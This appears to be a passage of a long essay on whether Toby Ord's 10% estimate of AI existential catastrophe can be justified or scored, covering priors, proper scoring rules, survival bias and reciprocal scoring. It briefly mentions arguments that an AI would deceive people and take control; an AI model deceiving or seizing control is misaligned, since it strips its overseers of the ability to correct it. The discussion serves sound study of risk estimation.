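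Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for long-range and unique events can be useful in policy. She argues, among other things, that numbers can complement scenario planning and make forecasters accountable by showing who is consistently right about the progress of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept part of this, since they favour forecasts of AI milestones, where a record can build up. But they deny that a good record on milestones shows skill at forecasting a catastrophe.

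### A sceptical starting point also needs a defence

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Koehler suggested to Ord that a more cautious approach, when the evidence is weak, might be to start from a low estimate, move it only a little, and conclude that humanity probably won't die out, since it hasn't yet.

Ord said that people are playing a role in scientific debate when they require whoever makes a surprising claim to prove it. In his view, a rational person doesn't form beliefs this way: "You should take a realistic stance on everything." On the Bayesian account, everyone starts with some credence (a prior) and adjusts it as evidence comes in. A prior near zero is therefore as much a claim about the world as a prior of one half, and it also has to be defended.

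The prior matters so much here because there is little evidence to correct it. Suppose two people learn something that is ten times more probable if AI will end in catastrophe than if it will not. The one who started at one in 1,000 will move to about 1%, and the one who started at one in ten will move to about 53%. With enough evidence they would eventually agree, but Ord doubted that there was enough to make everyone agree. No evidence could change a prior of exactly zero, which *Red teaming* comes close to recommending.

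Sceptical priors can also rule out too much. The philosopher William MacAskill had argued that if humanity might last a million centuries, the prior chance that this century is the most important one should be very small, perhaps one in a million. Ord objected that a century in which humanity died out would very plausibly be the most important one, so MacAskill's prior would nearly rule out extinction this century before anyone had examined the risks. Ord preferred a prior that gives more weight to earlier times, since an event like extinction can happen only once. About 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which by his reckoning brings the prior closer to one in 20. The two men's priors differed by a factor of about 50,000, though they were friends who had discussed the same arguments for years.

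Koehler and Wiblin objected that if uncertainty is a reason to worry, people should worry most about whatever they know least about, including things nobody has thought of. Ord agreed that he needed more than uncertainty. His estimate also depends on the comparison between humans and other species, and on the arguments that an AI would have reasons to deceive people and take control. Without these, he would be "a lot less concerned".

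He also allowed that scepticism can serve a purpose where people are biased, and a sceptic could rely heavily on that concession. Narayanan and Kapoor think the field has strong biases, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and people who worry about doom are more likely to take up forecasting. That is a sensible reason to give less weight to the opinions Ord relied on, but it doesn't show how much less, and it doesn't justify starting from a probability near zero.

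### What numbers do that words do not

Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events mainly because the verbal alternatives are less precise. People already call such events "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and nobody thinks this is meaningless. But humans are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, although only the second would require new laws of physics. Similarly, "unlikely" covers both a 5% chance and a 25% chance, and a space agency might act quite differently on each.

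Alexander also denies that giving an exact number means claiming to know more than one does. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin bent in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The number gives the relative likelihood of the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. If people still object to the word "probability", Alexander suggests that they use "shmrobability" instead and treat it in exactly the same way.

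Alexander goes too far when he adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. An equally ignorant person might list four possible outcomes: extinction, permanent collapse, an inescapable bad future and survival. Weighting them equally would make the chance of catastrophe 75%, so complete ignorance does not yield any particular number. His better point is that nobody is completely ignorant, since everyone knows that the world has survived a long time and that most technologies do not destroy it.

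The podcasters Chugg and Masrani (2024), in *contra scott alexander on probability*, reject all five of Alexander's arguments, though they do not defend the view that every probability is a frequency. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani recommends a way of deciding without credences, in which people propose courses of action, criticise and improve them, and choose whichever best survives. Many good decisions are made this way. But when a committee argues over whether to spend a million dollars or a billion on a danger, somebody will object that one plan assumes too much danger and another too little, and the committee will then need either numbers or vague words to describe how likely the danger is.

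Numbers also help people discover disagreements that a word like "serious" would hide. The forum post *In partial defence of p(doom)* therefore recommends asking employees of AI companies for their estimate, because someone who answers 80% needs a different conversation from someone who answers below 1%. Its author finds the number much less useful between people who already know the arguments.

Still, Alexander and his best-known opponents are not far apart. He says people should treat probabilities about AI as more tentative than those about a Mars landing or an impeachment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite his essay and say they largely agree that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. They object that these particular probabilities are unreliable and that governments might act on them. Alexander's defence does not answer that objection, because a number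 can clearly express an opinion that has little evidence behind it.

### A factor of three, higher or lower

Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be" out by a factor of three. A thermometer can read too high because there is a real temperature, but it is less clear what true value a credence could be above or below.

Ord explained his estimate to Wiblin and colleagues by imagining someone far better informed than anyone alive today. He did not know what probability that person would give to a catastrophe from AI, so he spread his belief over a broad range of possible values and took the average, which was 10%. The range can be wide even though the credence is a single number.

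The average puts a limit on what the range can look like. Suppose Ord thought the informed person's figure was either 3⅓%, 10% or 30%. If he thought these equally likely, the average would be about 14%. To get 10%, he has to think the low figure three times as likely as the high one, for example with weights of 30%, 60% and 10%:

0.3 × 3⅓% + 0.6 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 1% + 6% + 3% = 10%

If the correct figure is either three times Ord's estimate or a third of it, his estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

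Aird was surprised that the factor was only three. He thought that doubt about orders of magnitude might still be appropriate after years of research. In his view, the real risk from AI could be a hundred times lower than one in ten, though hardly a hundred times higher. He was especially surprised because Ord had argued elsewhere that people should allow for mistakes in their own reasoning.

The reader who doubted that a credence could be accurate replied that Ord was describing how far new information might change his estimate. On this view, Ord thought he could be persuaded of 3% or 30%, but not of much less or more. The reader also suggested that the factor might come from rounding. A number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by a factor of at most the square root of ten, about 3.2. That could explain "one in 1,000", but not the "one in 30" that Ord gave for engineered pandemics,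 because 30 is not a power of ten.

Aird still found it odd that Ord's estimate could move by no more than a factor of three, and wondered whether Ord meant only that an error of that size would not surprise him. This milder reading fits Ord's wording, because "easily" suggests a typical error rather than the largest possible one. It also fits his tolerance of a 2% estimate and his remark in the interview that estimates of large, uncertain risks could change the most with the least new evidence.

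Two people can both assign a probability of 10% and have very different beliefs. One may be confident that better information would leave the figure at about 10%. The other may think there is a 90% chance it would fall to 1% and a 10% chance it would rise to 91%, which also averages 10%. They should accept the same bets today, but the second has much more to gain from research, which would probably show that the danger is small and might show that it is overwhelming.

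Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects to averages on similar grounds. He thinks they mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. Showing it would have improved Ord's table. The second person's 10% is still the right number to use if they must act before learning more, but it poorly describes what they expect to find out.

### The quarrel of autumn 2026

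Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then posted that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill everyone, and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that current risks were low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, 2026).

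Hubinger's figure is a far stronger claim than Ord's, though the two look similar. Ord's 10%, spread evenly over the hundred years it covers, is about 1% per decade for any existential catastrophe from AI. Hubinger gave extinction alone more than ten times that probability.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). He also said that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because if nobody knows how to make an estimate, Hinton has no firm grounds for ruling out 1%. Ord was more lenient in 2020, when Wiblin asked him about people who were 95% confident that AGI would go well. He called that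 a strong claim but not an unreasonable one.

In *Enough predictions*, Scribner (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, called predictions of doom "hurtful" and said that Hinton's figure came from neither science nor research. Hinton replied in October, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he was not predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said that if someone told you a car had a 10% chance of overturning, you would not get in. But the example only works if the number is roughly right, because people get into cars every day knowing that there is a very small chance of a fatal crash.

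Almost nobody in this dispute claimed that the figures were meaningless. The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that technical people can usefully put probabilities on their beliefs to compare and update them. His complaint is about expertise, since epidemiologists in the Covid pandemic had earlier outbreaks to study, whereas nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. He adds that Hubinger finished university only in 2019, but this carries little weight, because a computer scientist with forty years' experience has not observed such an extinction either.

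Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a better version of this complaint. If AI might kill everyone by helping someone design a virus, the danger depends partly on facts about viruses and public health, which AI researchers have not established. If it might do so with nuclear weapons, different experts are relevant. If AI systems might come to dominate people, he would look to the history of how humans have dominated one another. Estimating the whole risk requires knowledge from all these fields, which few people have. But AI researchers can help assess whether a system would try to take control, which Ord considers the main danger.

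Gold also worries that most people, including journalists, will take "10%" from the head of alignment science as an expert measurement, so he says researchers should explain the dangers without giving a probability. Press coverage gave him some support. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) misattributed Hubinger's number to Coxon in its headline and cut the period from ten years to four. 凤凰网 also credited the figure to Coxon. An earlier forum post, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, called it a strategic error to present AI risk as an explicit probability, because most people find such probabilities strange and campaigners had persuaded the world to take climate change and nuclear war seriously without them.

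Ord's reason for using numbers also concerned his readers, who he thought would otherwise have to guess what he meant by "serious". Both he and Gold may be right, Ord about people who read a whole book with its caveats and Gold about people who see a headline. Whether either is right about readers has no bearing on whether one in ten is a reasonable estimate.

Harford asked what such forecasts are for, since people make them to start conversations, attract attention and build reputations, and only sometimes to improve a decision. Even an accurate forecast may not do that. He describes a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not consider whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Ord's 10% is similarly limited, because a government that accepted it would still not know whether to prepare for a system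 that seizes power or for a slow handover that nobody resists.

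## Why a proper scoring rule cannot grade this forecast

If a judge in 2120 could say for certain whether unaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe, despite the difficulty of defining one, anyone could score Ord's estimate with the formulas that meteorologists use for rain forecasts. But the score would hardly distinguish his one in ten from an estimate of one in fifty.

### Two ways to mark a probability

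Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the best-known proper scoring rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Earlier scoring schemes had led forecasters into what he called "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a scheme that gave them no reason to say anything except what they believed.

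The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier himself added up the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his scores are twice as large.)

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. The same forecast of rain would get −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 on a wet day and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 on a dry one. The standard modern treatment, *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007), credits this score to the statistician I. J. Good. He proposed it in *Rational Decisions*, a 1951 lecture published the next year, as a way to encourage people to make accurate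 probability estimates. The log score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, but an infinite log score.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best mark if they state their true credence. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be the forecaster's credence and p the figure they state. Their expected score is

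q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term of the second line depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone with credence q who forecast p would expect a penalty of q + (1 − 2q)p, and someone whose credence was 10% would minimise it by forecasting zero. Gneiting and Raftery similarly warn that a linear score for forecasts of quantities is intuitively appealing but improper.

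The proof concerns the *expected* score, an average over both outcomes weighted by the forecaster's own credence. An honest forecaster can still get a worse score in a particular case. If Ord's credence is 10%, he expects a score of 0.09 from reporting 10% and 0.0964 from reporting 2%, so the honest forecast has a slightly better expected score. But he also thinks there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe, and in that case 2% gets the better score.

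By Ord's own estimate, a rival who put the chance of catastrophe at zero would have a nine in ten chance of scoring better than him. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat his system by putting down only zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself". That is true of someone who forecasts the weather every day, because the occasional large penalties add up, but someone who makes a single forecast about an unlikely event will probably avoid the penalty.

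### What a safe century would show

The table gives both scores for three possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier score, no catastrophe | Brier score, catastrophe | Log score, no catastrophe | Log score, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

On a single event, a proper scoring rule gives the best score to the forecaster who assigned the highest probability to what happened. If the century passes without an existential catastrophe from AI, a forecast of 2% scores better than Ord's 10%, which scores better than 50%. If there is a catastrophe, the order reverses. In either case, the ranking doesn't depend on how well each forecaster reasoned.

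The order also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. The likelihood ratio measures this, as it is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. A safe century has a 98% chance if the 2% forecast is right and a 90% chance if Ord is right, so it favours the 2% forecast by a ratio of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09 to 1. Someone who began the century thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right would end it 52% confident in the lower one.

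| Forecasts compared | After a safe century | After a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 1.09 to 1 for 2% | 5 to 1 for 10% |
| 10% and 50% | 1.8 to 1 for 10% | 5 to 1 for 50% |
| 10% and 95% | 18 to 1 for 10% | 9.5 to 1 for 95% |

The log score contains the same information, since the difference between two people's log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The statistician Glenn Shafer's *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) treats a stated probability as an offer to bet, and measures the evidence against it by how many times a challenger multiplies their stake. A sceptic who believed 2%, and staked a dollar against Ord's 10% on that basis, would have $1.09 after a century without an existential catastrophe from AI. Someone who agreed with Ord and staked a dollar the same way against a forecast of 95% would have $18.

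Survival would therefore count heavily against people who had been nearly certain of doom, and somewhat against those who had said one in two. It would do almost nothing to settle Ord's disagreement with the sceptics, and little to narrow his own range. He allowed that his figure could easily be out by a factor of three, and a safe century would favour 3% over 30% by only about 1.4 to 1.

The test would not settle even much wider disagreements. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helps to run the Forecasting Research Institute, described the institute's study of people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. These estimates differ by a factor of 250, but if humanity reaches 2100 safely, that outcome will favour the sceptics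 by only 1.33 to 1.

The 2016 American presidential election shows the same asymmetry in a case where the outcome is known. According to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017), FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance on the morning of the vote, The New York Times 91%, The Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. Donald Trump won, which favours FiveThirtyEight's forecast over Princeton's by 28 to 1. A Clinton win would have favoured Princeton's over FiveThirtyEight's by less than 1.4 to 1. The Huffington Post's forecaster later wrote for the Center for Politics about spending a lot of time working out what had gone wrong. FiveThirtyEight had much less to explain, but Trump's win did not show that 72% was right, and a forecast of 60% would have scored better.

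### Thirty-six centuries

One way to see how little a single century can show is to ask how many it would take. Imagine that someone could run the century over and over, independently and with the same risk each time, and keep count of the catastrophes. If 10% is the right figure, each run adds on average

0.1 × ln(0.10/0.02) + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.98) ≈ 0.084

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in its favour over 2%. Statisticians know this quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Gneiting and Raftery show that it is also the expected advantage in log score of the right forecast over the wrong one. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of about 3.00, so reaching them would take about 36 centuries on this average.

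If 2% is right, the evidence comes in more slowly:

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.90) ≈ 0.051

It would then take about 59 centuries. The times differ because catastrophes are the informative events, and there are fewer of them when the risk is low.

Humanity cannot collect such a record. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so the record would end with the first one. The level of risk also differs from century to century. Ord's estimate is for the hundred years in which he thinks people may first build AGI, so neither the seventeenth century nor the twenty-fifth would be another trial of it.

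### Events too improbable to happen

A single event can discredit a forecast that gave it a probability near zero. Cournot's principle holds that an event with a very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. If it does happen, people should reject the theory that gave it that probability.

*The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) traces the principle from Jacob Bernoulli's treatise of 1713 to Andrei Kolmogorov, who set out the modern axioms of probability in 1933. The French mathematician Paul Lévy took the strongest position, that the principle is probability's only connection with reality. If Lévy is right, no event could contradict a single forecast of 10%.

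The event has to be singled out in advance because improbable things happen all the time. In Shafer's example, some lottery ticket wins even though each had a tiny chance. Ord named his event and period in 2020, but neither outcome would be improbable enough under his estimate to discredit it.

How small a probability must be before it can be dismissed is partly a matter of taste. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon counted anything with a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as morally certain. In 1939 the mathematician Émile Borel set the threshold at one in a million for human affairs and one in a thousand million million for the Earth as a whole. Ord gives a catastrophe one chance in ten and a safe century nine in ten, so both outcomes are far too probable to dismiss by any of these standards, as they would be under a sceptic's estimate of 2%.

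By Buffon's standard, a safe century would not refute even a pessimist who put the chance of catastrophe at 95%. That forecast leaves a 5% chance of survival, which is about the level at which many scientists reject a hypothesis but 500 times Buffon's limit. A safe century would refute the pessimist only if they had put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99% or more. One event could, however, discredit some of the other figures in Ord's table. He gives an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet one chance in a million. If that happened, it would count against his figure by Borel's standard, though there might be no survivors to score the forecast.

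### Why calibration needs many forecasts

Forecasts with probabilities between 0% and 100% can be tested only in large numbers. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Brier's paper includes an early example with 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecast was between 80% and 100%, it rained only half the time, and when the forecast was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. The forecasters evidently overestimated the chance of rain, and Brier recommended that they adjust their scale. Nobody could have learned this from a single day, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should see a dry day after one in ten forecasts of 90%.

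Judging low-probability forecasts takes an especially long record. If someone gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated events and none of them happens, that is only weak evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see the same result 35% of the time.

Evidence of forecasting skill can build up slowly, as American presidential elections show. The elections come every four years, and many forecasters predict each one with the help of polls. Even so, *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) found that there have been too few elections to support claims of skill.

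Scoring Ord's whole table of eleven sources of risk would not solve this problem. On his own figures, there is about an 82% chance that none of them causes an existential catastrophe by 2120. His average Brier score would then be about 0.001, which looks excellent, but a forecaster who gave all eleven a probability of zero would do even better. The rows are also not separate trials, since one existential catastrophe could leave little for the others to destroy.

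Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasters also can't easily establish their credibility on this question through their record on other questions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events.

### When the markers have to survive

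So far the judge has been able to give a mark whatever happened. Suppose instead that forecasters get marks only if there is somebody left to hand them out. A forecaster who says p then gets p² if the century is safe and no mark at all if it is not. Counting the missing mark as zero, the expected loss is

(1 − q)p²

This expected penalty is smallest at p = 0 for every credence short of certainty. A forecaster who privately thinks there is a 60% chance of catastrophe does best by reporting zero, and so does one who thinks there is a 1% chance, so the rule is no longer proper.

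Ord's definition makes the problem less stark, because it includes futures in which people survive under an AI's control. Someone might still be able to mark forecasts in a few of those futures. If s is the chance that anyone does so after a catastrophe, the expected loss becomes

sq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and the best figure to report is

p = sq / (sq + 1 − q)

If a forecaster's credence is 10%, and the forecast has a 50% chance of being scored after a catastrophe but is certain to be scored otherwise, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 5%. If the chance of being scored after a catastrophe is only 10%, the best report falls to about 1%. Reporting the true credence is best only when the forecast is equally likely to be scored whether or not a catastrophe happens.

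One commenter recommended giving human extinction by 2100 the lowest probability Metaculus allows, because the forecaster will collect as many points as possible if humanity survives and nobody will care if it doesn't. The commenter called this "pseudo humorous", but a forum user who quoted it under *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an EA Forum post about Metaculus forecasts, suspected that some forecasters took such advice seriously.

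They can't all have followed it. In September 2023 the site's weighted forecast gave AI a 3.39% chance of killing at least 95% of people by 2100, up from 1.56% in June 2022. That is some evidence of sincerity, but it comes from the forecasters' behaviour, not the scoring rule. The figure could still be lower than it would be if everyone had answered honestly, and the figure alone doesn't show by how much.

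### Warnings that work

Ord's estimate, unlike a forecast of rain, could affect the outcome. He published it partly because he hoped that people would respond to the danger, and if they respond well enough, the catastrophe will not happen.

Election forecasts have a milder form of this problem. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which forecasts of each candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. If the favourite's supporters stay at home, the forecast can make the favourite less likely to win. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that parties, campaign organisations and investors also watch these forecasts.

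Karger thinks that better weather forecasts have clearly saved lives, because people used to have no warning that a storm was coming. A good warning can reduce the number of deaths from a hurricane, but it does not divert the hurricane, so meteorologists can still check whether it arrived. A forecast of the death toll would be much harder to score, because the toll depends on who heeds the warning. Ord's estimate is more like a forecast of the death toll, because it is the chance that the disaster happens despite whatever people do to prevent it.

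The proof that the Brier score is proper also fails here, because it assumes that the forecast does not change the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk would be 20% without any warning, and that each percentage point in a published forecast prompts people to reduce the risk by one point. A forecast of 10% would then be accurate, because it would bring the risk down to 10%, and its expected Brier score would be 0.09. A forecast of 20% would bring the risk down to zero and score 0.2² = 0.04. Lower Brier scores are better, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating the risk than by forecasting it accurately.

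One philosopher's estimate could hardly have so large an effect, although many people's warnings together might have a considerable one. Like the 10% in the example, Ord's figure already allows for some response. That is the right way to make such a forecast, but it makes a safe century even harder to interpret. Survival might mean that AI was never very dangerous, or that it was dangerous but people took precautions, as Ord expected. Telling these apart would require knowing what would have happened if everyone had carried on as before. Ord's "business as usual" figure is a claim about that world, which nobody will observe, so even a perfect record of the century could not be used to score it.

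### A reward in 2120

Scoring rules are supposed to encourage care and honesty as well as measure them. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes how researchers in the 1970s developed them for meteorology, economics and psychology. A weather forecaster gets a score the next day and can learn from it. Ord's estimate runs to 2120, when almost nobody who was an adult in 2020 will be alive to learn from a score.

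A cash prize doesn't solve this, because a payment so far off gives a forecaster little reason to report their true credence. Suppose a foundation promises a forecaster $1,000 in 2120, less $1,000 times their Brier score. As worked out above, someone with a credence of 10% expects to lose 0.0064 of a point by saying 2%, which comes to $6.40. At an interest rate of 3%, $6.40 in a hundred years is worth about 33 cents today. A forecaster who would gain more than that from sounding calm, perhaps by avoiding an argument with colleagues, has a better reason to say 2% than the prize gives them to say 10%. Someone who would gain from sounding alarmed has a similar reason to overstate the risk.

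Commenters on the EA Forum post used this delay to defend Metaculus forecasters against the charge of gaming the system. One of them multiplied a 6% chance that the site will exist in 2100, a 1% chance that the user will be alive and a 15% chance that the user will still care. The result is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the points will ever matter to anyone, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the temptation to say zero. This is a fair defence, but it also means that the points have no effect on the forecasters and that any honesty they show has another source.

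Harford traces the usual remedy for vague predictions to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research on expert prediction led to the first tournaments of superforecasters. Tetlock recommends tying a forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford observes that waiting is not fully satisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will die. It is not much better if everyone lives, because forecasters will have lived with the consequences of their forecasts for decades without knowing whether they were right.

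### Giving it a score anyway

Ord's forecast can still be scored, because a proper scoring rule can be applied to a single forecast. His Brier score will be 0.01 if there is no catastrophe by 2120 and 0.81 if there is one.

If no catastrophe occurs, everyone who said 10% would score 0.01, including someone who drew the number from a hat. Someone who had never heard of AI and assumed that the world would carry on would score better. Ord has a nine-in-ten chance of getting this score if his estimate is exactly right, and a higher chance if the real risk is much lower. A reader in 2120 could infer from the score only what Ord had forecast and what had happened, and could look up both without it.

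Meteorologists commonly make a bare score more informative by comparing it with the score of a simple reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of predicting the temperature in Seattle on 4 July from past temperatures on that date. The "skill score" is the forecaster's improvement over the reference, divided by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. The historical record contains no existential catastrophes, so the obvious reference forecast is a probability of zero. After a safe century, that reference would be perfect, leaving no room for improvement, and calculating the skill score would require dividing by zero.

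A catastrophe would be more informative. It would favour Ord by 5 to 1 over someone who had said 2%, which is respectable evidence, though far from proof. But it is the outcome in which people are least likely to be able to compare forecasts.

The objection has some force for a person or method that produces many forecasts. A score of 0.01 could be one entry in a long record, like the score for one day's rain forecast, and the whole record might be useful evidence about the forecaster. But nearly all of that evidence would come from forecasts other than Ord's estimate. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Tetlock and his colleagues listed long-range scenarios among the topics that "resist objective scoring" and instead proposed measures of forecasting skill that do not depend on the outcome.

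## Ways to judge a forecast without waiting for the outcome

Some researchers have tried to judge long-range forecasts before their deadlines by comparing them with the opinions of other skilled people, checking that a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, or looking at the forecaster's results on questions that resolve sooner. Anyone could apply most of these methods to Ord's 10% today, but a forecaster can do well on all of them and still be badly wrong about AI.

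### Paying forecasters to match each other

Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with the opinion of a second group instead of with the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into two groups, and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The organisers can work out the payments as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about 2120.

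The idea is that a forecaster who expects the other group to look carefully for the right answer can best predict that group's median by looking for it too. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a stable Schelling point, meaning one that people settle on when they have to match each other without communicating.

Suppose the five members of group B put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 4% and 10%. Their median is 1%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, members of group A would do as follows:

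| Forecast in group A | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 4% | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.0081 |

Someone in group A who agrees with Ord but expects group B to be sceptical does best to hide her opinion. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that group B's median is 1% and a 30% chance that it is 5%, her best answer is the average, 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%. Her own estimate of 10% matters only as a clue to what other careful people might think.

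The method can therefore reward a whole group for being wrong. If everyone in both groups privately believes 10% but expects the others to say 1%, they will all write 1% and receive perfect scores, and the organisers will report a consensus that nobody holds. The groups could just as easily settle on 10%, because Ord's figure is well known and people who have to match strangers may choose a familiar number. The payments would not depend on how dangerous AI is in either case.

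Karger and colleagues discuss a similar problem using three imaginary forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can write zero without doing any work, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million by serious modelling. If they win a prize only when all three agree, any of the three answers is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues propose including someone like Anna, who is known to always do the serious modelling, so that Bob and Charlie have to do it too if they want to match her.

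This deals with laziness, but it assumes that people who work hard expect others who do to reach the same answer. That may be reasonable for some questions, but it isn't for AI risk, because the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) still disagreed widely after months of argument.

Private information is another difficulty. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language would score worse by using it if the other group has not seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Large teams would not help with a fact that only the staff of one AI company know and are not allowed to share. Friends on opposite teams could also cheat, so the organisers suggest keeping team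 membership anonymous.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would resolve within weeks, on topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. The second could win the same prizes by coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions. The third was told that the prizes would be drawn at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

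This is good evidence that people will work hard to predict an expert panel. But the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for accuracy prizes themselves, so they had a reason to be right about the world. Nobody can give a panel that incentive when it forecasts a catastrophe in 2120. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when neither the panel nor the people predicting it will ever learn the answer.

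A second study came closer to Ord's case. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American Covid deaths each of eleven policies, and two combinations of policies, would prevent. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government did not adopt. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. However, the forecasters could draw on a long history of epidemics, and there is no comparable history of AI takeovers.

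Under reciprocal scoring, the penalty for a 10% forecast depends on who is in the other group. In the XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. A 10% forecast would get a penalty of about 0.0093 against the superforecasters and 0.0049 against the experts. These penalties do not apply directly to Ord, because his event is broader and his period longer, but they show that the choice of panel could almost double the penalty for the same forecast.

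### Peer prediction and self-resolving markets

Reciprocal scoring is one kind of peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people by comparing their answers with other people's. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Respondents give their own opinion and predict how many others will share it, and they score higher if their opinion turns out to be more common than people predicted.

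Suppose 100 researchers say whether the risk from AI is above 5%. Thirty say yes, though everyone predicted only twenty would. Each person who said yes gets ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41 for their opinion, and each person who said no gets ln(0.70/0.80) ≈ −0.13. (A further score rewards accurate predictions of the split.) A minority can win, so the method penalizes unusual opinions less than reciprocal scoring does. It encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so someone who believes yes will usually expect yes to be more common than other people predict.

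Karger and colleagues cite later work showing that Prelec's method makes people more honest in online surveys. The mathematical argument for the method requires respondents to start from shared assumptions, which people who disagree about AI often don't have. Even if all 100 respondents answered honestly, their answers would only show what they believe, and 30 of them could sincerely think the risk is above 5% and be wrong.

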